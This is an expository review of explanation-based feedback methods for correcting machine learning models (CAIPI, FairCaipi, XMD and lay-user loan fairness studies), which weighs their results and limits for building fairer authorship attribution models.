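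When XMD shows single texts, it uses only those that the model classified correctly. The feedback identifies which words support the true label, and applying it to the explanation of a wrong prediction could reinforce the mistake. This restriction makes sense for training but is a drawback for authorship, because people are most likely to notice a bad reason when the model attributes a text to the wrong person. The restriction does not apply to words marked "remove" in the list view.

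The accuracy tests involved no clicking. Lee and colleagues simulated users with words that people had previously marked as important in film reviews, and with group words for hate speech. The table shows accuracy with two versions of the penalty, which use the squared and the absolute distance. The hate speech rows show the variant that applies it to all training texts:

| Task | Test texts | No feedback | Squared distance | Absolute distance |
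|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | same collection (film reviews) | 93.4% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | 89.1% | 88.4% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment | Yelp reviews | 89.0% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Sentiment | other film reviews | 82.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Hate speech | same collection (Stormfront) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Hate speech | HatEval | 88.2% | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| Hate speech | Gab | 64.5% | 63.8% | 66.5% |
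| Hate speech | Latent Hatred | 67.2% | 67.0% | 70.2% |

Feedback on sentiment clearly helped with unfamiliar texts, although the paper's headline gain of "up to 18%" doesn't match its tables, where the largest gain is 12.5 points, or 15%. Penalising group words had mixed effects. Applying the penalty only to texts that the model had misclassified raised accuracy on Latent Hatred to 70.3% but lowered it on HatEval to 86.3%. Lee and colleagues did not measure error rates by group, so we can't tell from these tests whether the hate speech models became fairer.

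Two graduate students took about 60 seconds per text with XMD and about 110 seconds when marking important words from scratch. Marking the words may be worthwhile for clearer explanations, but it doesn't guarantee fairness. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2026) trained attention to match words that people had marked. By their measure, the resulting explanations were 2.4 times better than those of existing methods, but fairness was only competitive.

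### No word to swap for a style

An authorship developer could use the same penalty against words that can go on a list, such as "visa", country names and the jargon of a particular forum. In an embedding model, where a word has no score of its own, the penalty could apply to the change in similarity when the listed words $T$ disappear from both texts:

$$\big(s(x,y)-s(x_{-T},\,y_{-T})\big)^2$$

Swaps would also work for some of these words. If two texts mention Poland, an analyst could change it to Spain in one and see whether the similarity falls.

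Group-typical style is harder to handle than identity words because there is no list of its features. A missing "the", for example, has no equivalent in another group that could be swapped in. Rewriting a learner's text as a native speaker might have written it would change articles, prepositions, word order and vocabulary all at once, and a language model doing the rewriting would add its own stylistic patterns.

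A swap also means something different for an authorship model. Whether a comment is abusive usually doesn't depend on which religion it names, so a prediction that changes with the religion is questionable. But an authorship model is supposed to respond to style. If someone changes all of a text's British spellings to American ones, a good model should become less confident that a British suspect wrote it. A large change in the prediction therefore shows that the model relies on spelling, but not that this reliance is unfair.

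Even with a list of identity words, penalising "visa" may shift the weight to "embassy", as deleting the word may. If the two words always appear together and equally often in a linear model's training texts, the penalty can reduce the attribution score of "visa" to zero without changing any decision on such texts.

Real networks may behave better than this. Wang and colleagues repeated their gender experiments with a list of only five pronouns, while still measuring fairness with 222 words per gender, and the penalty worked almost as well. Kennedy and colleagues found that "mosques", which was not on their list, fell 260 places in BERT's ranking of important words after the penalty. But the unrelated word "nitrous" fell 597 places, so the ranking may have been unstable. Pronouns also make an unusually good short list because they are common and closely tied to gender. No five words represent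 writing in a second language nearly as well, and a model penalised for relying on the rate of "the" could still recognise learners by their prepositions.

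## Feedback over repeated rounds

A corrected model may still recognise learners by other habits and need correcting again, so several research groups have built systems that collect feedback over repeated rounds. To show that this process makes a model fairer over time, a study needs to measure fairness after each round. It should do so on people whose cases the users never saw, because corrections can overfit the cases they did see. The study also needs a comparison model that receives the same new data without the corrections, because extra data alone can narrow a gap between groups.

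Let $G_t$ be the gap in false matches between two groups after $t$ rounds of correction, and $H_t$ the gap in the comparison model. The corrections have then narrowed the gap by

$$(G_0-G_t)-(H_0-H_t)$$

If the gap falls from 10 points to 6 with corrections and from 10 to 7 without them, the corrections account for one point of the four-point drop. No study described below meets all of these conditions.

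### Teaching by counterexample

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) introduced CAIPI, the best-known system of this kind, which uses LIME to explain a model's predictions. In each round, CAIPI picks an unlabelled case that should be informative, typically one the model is unsure about, and shows the user the model's prediction and an explanation of it. If both are right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the features that shouldn't have counted.

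CAIPI then turns each marked feature into new training examples, called counterexamples. Each is a copy of the original case with the same label but a random or different value for the marked feature. For instance, if the user marks "visa" in a text by A, CAIPI might add three copies of the text that replace "visa" with other words, all labelled A. It then retrains the model and starts the next round.

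For a linear support vector machine, a short calculation shows why this can work. Such a model tries to give every training text a score of at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary. Take two copies of a text that differ only in containing "visa" twice or not at all. If both end up with a score of exactly 1, then

$$2\,w_{\text{visa}} - 0\,w_{\text{visa}} = 0$$

so the weight $w_{\text{visa}}$ must be zero. Copies that score above 1 put no such constraint on the weight, so the method encourages the model to ignore the word but doesn't force it to.

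Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on pictures of clothes, with a misleading clue in the training images. Without corrections, a neural network scored 97.8% on the training images and 48.2% on the test images. One counterexample per correction raised the test score to 82.1%, and five raised it to 85.8%. A penalty on the network's gradients did about as well, at 85.3%.

Deleting a word from copies of training texts would only partly break the link an authorship model learns between that word and an author. Suppose that A has ten training texts, eight of which mention visas, and that B has ten that don't. Adding three copies of each of the eight, with the word removed, reduces the share of A's texts that mention visas from 80% to 24%. The model must now identify most of A's texts without the word. But every text that mentions a visa is still by A, so the data gives no reason not to treat the word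 as evidence for A. Somebody would also have to add "visa" to texts by B.

CAIPI is also designed for cases where the user knows the true author. When the model predicts the wrong author, the user corrects the prediction but doesn't correct the faulty reason behind it. An investigator with an anonymous text can't correct the prediction either, because they don't know who wrote the text.

### FairCaipi and its simulated user

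Heidrich, Slany and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to fairness in *FairCaipi*. They used the German Credit data, which classify 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. In these data, 72% of the men and 65% of the women are labelled good risks. They first trained a random forest on 550 labelled applicants, drew the cases for feedback from another 150, and kept 300 for testing.

A program, not a person, gave the feedback. It supplied the true labels and applied a fixed rule to the explanations, which were Shapley values. Under this rule, an explanation was biased if being female counted noticeably towards a bad rating, or being male towards a good one. For each biased explanation of a correct prediction, the system added one copy of the applicant with the other gender and the same rating. This copy is a better counterexample than a text with "visa" deleted, because it puts the rating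 into the other group's data.

In 100 rounds, the program corrected about 35 labels and 30 explanations. The comparison was with an uncorrected forest and with Reweighing, which weights the training data so that ratings are independent of gender. The table shows gaps between men and women in percentage points:

| Measure | Uncorrected | FairCaipi, round 100 | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants rated bad | 8.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
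| Good risks rated good | 5.1 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| Bad risks rated good | 26.2 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Good ratings that were wrong | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% | 72% |

FairCaipi narrowed every gap without reducing accuracy. The paper doesn't specify whether the fairness figures come from the test applicants, but if they do, they are based on very few people. A test set of 300 would include about 33 women who were bad risks, so the largest improvement, 11 points, would amount to about four women (or six men). The accuracy gain is also uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the starting accuracy as 75%.

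Reweighing's reported gap of zero between women's and men's overall rates of good ratings is hard to believe. According to its other figures, women were less likely than men to get a good rating, both among good risks and among bad risks. Their overall rate must also have been lower, unless the women in the test were much better risks than the men. The zero may have been calculated from the reweighted training data instead of the model's decisions.

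More importantly, the experiment can't separate the effect of correcting explanations from the effect of adding data. The forest's training data gained 100 labelled applicants as well as the 30 or so counterexamples. A third forest trained on the same applicants without the counterexamples would have shown the effect of correcting the explanations.

Progress over the 100 rounds was also uneven. The gap in good ratings for bad risks came close to zero but began to widen again after round 80. Heidrich and colleagues report both the best and final values of each measure, but a developer would need data on a separate set of people to choose the best round.

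They also count a drop in the number of biased explanations as a success, but the rule was designed to produce that drop, so it doesn't prove that the model is fair. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation computed after training can certify fairness, because fairness depends on what would happen if the protected trait changed, which can't be determined from observed data without causal assumptions.

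Slany, one of FairCaipi's developers, is more cautious about the approach in a later thesis, *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2025). Slany finds that counterexamples make a random forest more likely to change its decisions, but not always for the better, and proposes a filter that skips counterexamples for unusual cases. In an authorship model, such a filter could skip corrections for the writers who need them, because a member of a small group may look like an outlier. Slany also describes "catastrophic feedback forgetting", in which a user's corrections are too few to affect the retrained model, as could easily happen with thirty corrected texts among 100,000.

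### Lay people judge loan decisions

Studies with real users have had more mixed results. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) showed 388 people a logistic regression's decisions on 300 loan applications. The model accepted foreigners at 0.718 times the rate for citizens. Participants could mark decisions as fair or unfair and change the weight of each attribute, and 230 of them suggested new weights.

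Averaging everyone's suggestions raised the ratio to 0.814, just enough to pass the 80% rule. But Nakao and colleagues applied the new weights only to the applications people had suggested them for, and measured fairness on those same 300 applications. The result is therefore closer to a set of case-by-case corrections than to a retrained model, and it doesn't show what would happen to new applicants.

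In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) did retrain the model, using a larger public dataset and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. In their first study, 58 lay users had 20 minutes to look through 1,000 applications, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and adjust the weights of 49 attributes. The users did not see the effects of their feedback.

Afterwards, the researchers added the marked applications to the 70,000 in the training data, reversing the decisions that users had called unfair and keeping those they had called fair. They also balanced the weights of old and new records, which should keep the old records from outweighing the feedback. Another version used only the "unfair" marks, and a third also used the attribute weights. In XGBoost, these weights control how often training considers an attribute, so they only loosely match the importance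 that users thought they were setting. The test set was 30,000 other applicants.

In the second study, 66 people judged 100 applications with a different training set of 10,000. They could mark decisions as unfair but not as fair, and could again change weights. After every piece of feedback, the system retrained that person's model and showed its accuracy and two measures of group fairness. Participants could undo their last change.

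The table shows the results of pooling everyone's feedback in each study. The acceptance ratio is the lowest group's acceptance rate divided by the highest group's, so 1 is ideal. The error gap is the average difference between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates, so 0 is ideal. Consistency measures how well each decision matches those for the five most similar applicants, and 1 is ideal.

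| Measure | Study 1: before | "Unfair" marks | Marks and weights | Study 2: before | "Unfair" marks | Marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Consistency | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Acceptance ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Acceptance ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
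| Acceptance ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Error gap, gender | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Error gap, marital status | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Error gap, age | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

In the first study, group fairness mostly improved, but only slightly. Individual fairness barely changed in consistency and became slightly worse on the Theil index. In the second study, where people could see the effects, most of the group measures got worse. Taka and colleagues describe the changes for gender as slight and say that the acceptance ratio stays above 0.8, but it fell to 0.78 in the version with weights. The decline was larger for age.

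The second study also had a different training set, a different screen and a model that was fairer to begin with, so it had less room to improve. Because of these differences, the results don't show that seeing the effects made people's feedback worse. Neither study compared users' feedback with reversing the same number of decisions at random. Random reversals would also reduce accuracy somewhat, and they might narrow gaps between groups by blurring the model's distinctions, so the small gains in the first study may owe little to the users' judgement.

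The individual models come closest to a test of repeated feedback, because the researchers retrained them after each correction. Fairness varied so much between corrections that Taka and colleagues report a running average over all rounds. This makes the trend easier to see, but the average reflects every model up to that point, not just the one the user ended up with. For example, if the acceptance ratio went from 0.80 to 0.85 to 0.60 over three corrections, the running average would be 0.75, well above the final model's 0.60.

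### When users disagree

In the study by Nakao and colleagues, 230 people changed weights. Applied individually, the changes made by 115 of them would have made the model fairer to foreigners, with an average ratio of 0.91, and those made by the other 115 would have made it less fair, with an average of 0.63. The two groups did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they did differ on other attributes, such as the applicant's credit risk level and the type of loan, so many users probably changed the outcome for foreigners without meaning to.

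Pooling worked well there because opposite suggestions partly cancelled out and what remained was helpful. It worked badly in Taka and colleagues' second study, where, on average, the individual models narrowed the error gap for age by 5% to 7% and the pooled model widened it by 13% to 24%. Nobody can tell in advance whether pooling will help or hurt.

The effect of feedback also depends on how the system records disagreement. Suppose ten people look at a rejected application, and six find the decision fair and four find it unfair. If the system adds all ten judgements to the training data, it adds six copies labelled "reject" and four labelled "accept", which favours the majority view. If it adds only the "unfair" judgements, it adds just the four copies labelled "accept", so the minority decides the outcome. The second study recorded only "unfair" judgements, because people had no way to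 mark a decision as fair. Everyone also saw the applications in the same order, which made the problem worse because many people gave feedback on the same few.

Users also had different ideas of fairness. Before starting the second study, 31 of the 66 participants chose "people should be treated the same" as the best description, 25 chose a version of group fairness, and 9 chose similar treatment of similar people. But the screen showed only measures of group fairness. The pooled models hardly improved by the standard of the 31 participants, which is that a decision should stay the same when only the applicant's gender, age or marital status changes. In the first study, more people changed the weight of car ownership than of gender or age, so many of them may have been thinking about who could afford the loan.

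Authorship analysts would probably disagree too. One may treat a regional dialect as good evidence, while another may mark it as a proxy for the writer's origin. If the system averages their feedback, the model will give the dialect half its former weight, which neither of them proposed. An organisation should settle such questions before it collects feedback. It should also record who marked what, in case someone uses feedback to steer suspicion towards or away from a particular person.

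### What people expect from giving feedback

Once people see why a model made its predictions, they want to correct it, whether or not their corrections make it fairer. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, each with 180 people, using a classifier that sorted emails by topic, hockey or baseball. The classifier was right about 76% of the time in the first experiment and 94% in the second. Half of the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted. A third of all participants could give no feedback, a third could correct the label, and a third could name three words the model should use.

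With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, and being able to give feedback had the opposite effect. The worst combination was an explanation with no way to respond to it. With the better classifier, frustration was low in every group, but people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who neither saw explanations nor gave feedback.

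The classifier never changed during the experiment, yet many people expected it to improve. Among those who had given no feedback on the weaker classifier, 53% predicted that it would correctly label an email it had previously got wrong. Only 13% explained that it had nothing to learn from. An analyst who overrules a bad attribution could easily make the same mistake and assume that the system has learned from the correction, when the same model will be used on the next suspect.

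Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback afterwards. Word suggestions raised the weaker classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to 86.2%, and corrected labels raised it to 83.6%. The better classifier gained about one point. The feedback helped almost equally whether or not people had seen an explanation, so in this task the highlighted words changed how people felt much more than they improved the corrections. The task was easy, though, since most people know which words belong to hockey. People may need explanations more when the right features are less obvious, as they are in authorship.

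### Explanations that go out of date

All of these experiments took place in a single session with fixed data. A real authorship system may stay in use for years, while its candidates take up new subjects and change how they write. An explanation can then become misleading even if nobody changes the model.

For instance, the semicolon in the early example counted as evidence for A, with a Shapley value of +0.8, because the average text contained three. Suppose that a few years later people use fewer semicolons and the average is 0.5. The semicolon's weight is still −0.4, so its Shapley value is now −0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.2, which is evidence against A, even though the model and the text are the same. A tool that still uses the old average will wrongly report the semicolon as evidence for A.

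Attributions averaged over many texts also go out of date. In the earlier collection, the rare word "visa" had an average attribution of 0.036, against 0.18 for "however". If a change in the law led people to mention visas twice in each of 30 texts out of 100, the average would rise to 0.54, making "visa" three times as important as "however". A model that an auditor had approved using the old list would then decide many cases by topic.

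Changes in a writer's habits can cause a false accusation. The learner whose texts contained "the" at an unusually low rate of 3% might reach 5% after several years of practice. A model trained on her old texts will still associate her with the low rate, so it may attribute an anonymous text by a newer learner to her. The explanation would accurately list the missing articles, even though she no longer habitually omits them.

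Old corrections have the same weakness, since a list of banned topic words from one year won't include the next year's topics. The remedy is to recalculate explanations and error rates on recent texts after each update. Wyss and Overdorf's audit of Reddit did part of this by testing on comments newer than the training data. None of the feedback studies above followed a model over time, so we don't know how quickly explanations become outdated for real writers.

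### No direct test on authorship

A brief search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that corrected an authorship model through feature attribution and then measured its fairness. An older or less obviously titled study may exist. The closest match was the shortlist audit by Alipoormolabashi and colleagues, which measures unfairness but doesn't try to correct a model through explanations.

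The loan studies are indirect evidence about authorship models. FairCaipi can swap the value of gender in a loan table because gender has its own column, but no single feature of a text holds the writer's first language. Heidrich and colleagues expect their method to fail when bias works through other features, because the protected trait may not appear in the explanation. Lay users also have some idea of whether income should affect a loan, but few people know how common a particular preposition error is among Polish speakers.

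Authorship attribution also differs from lending in that clearing one candidate may mean accusing another, while a bank can accept one more applicant without rejecting anyone else. A study of authorship would therefore have to count false accusations against everyone in the candidate set.

Wyss and Overdorf's Reddit data would be a reasonable starting point because they include successive comments by native and non-native speakers. Researchers could let analysts correct the model's explanations for half of the writers and repeat the forced misclassification test on the other half after each round. A second model would get the same new comments, labeled with the correct authors, but no corrected explanations.
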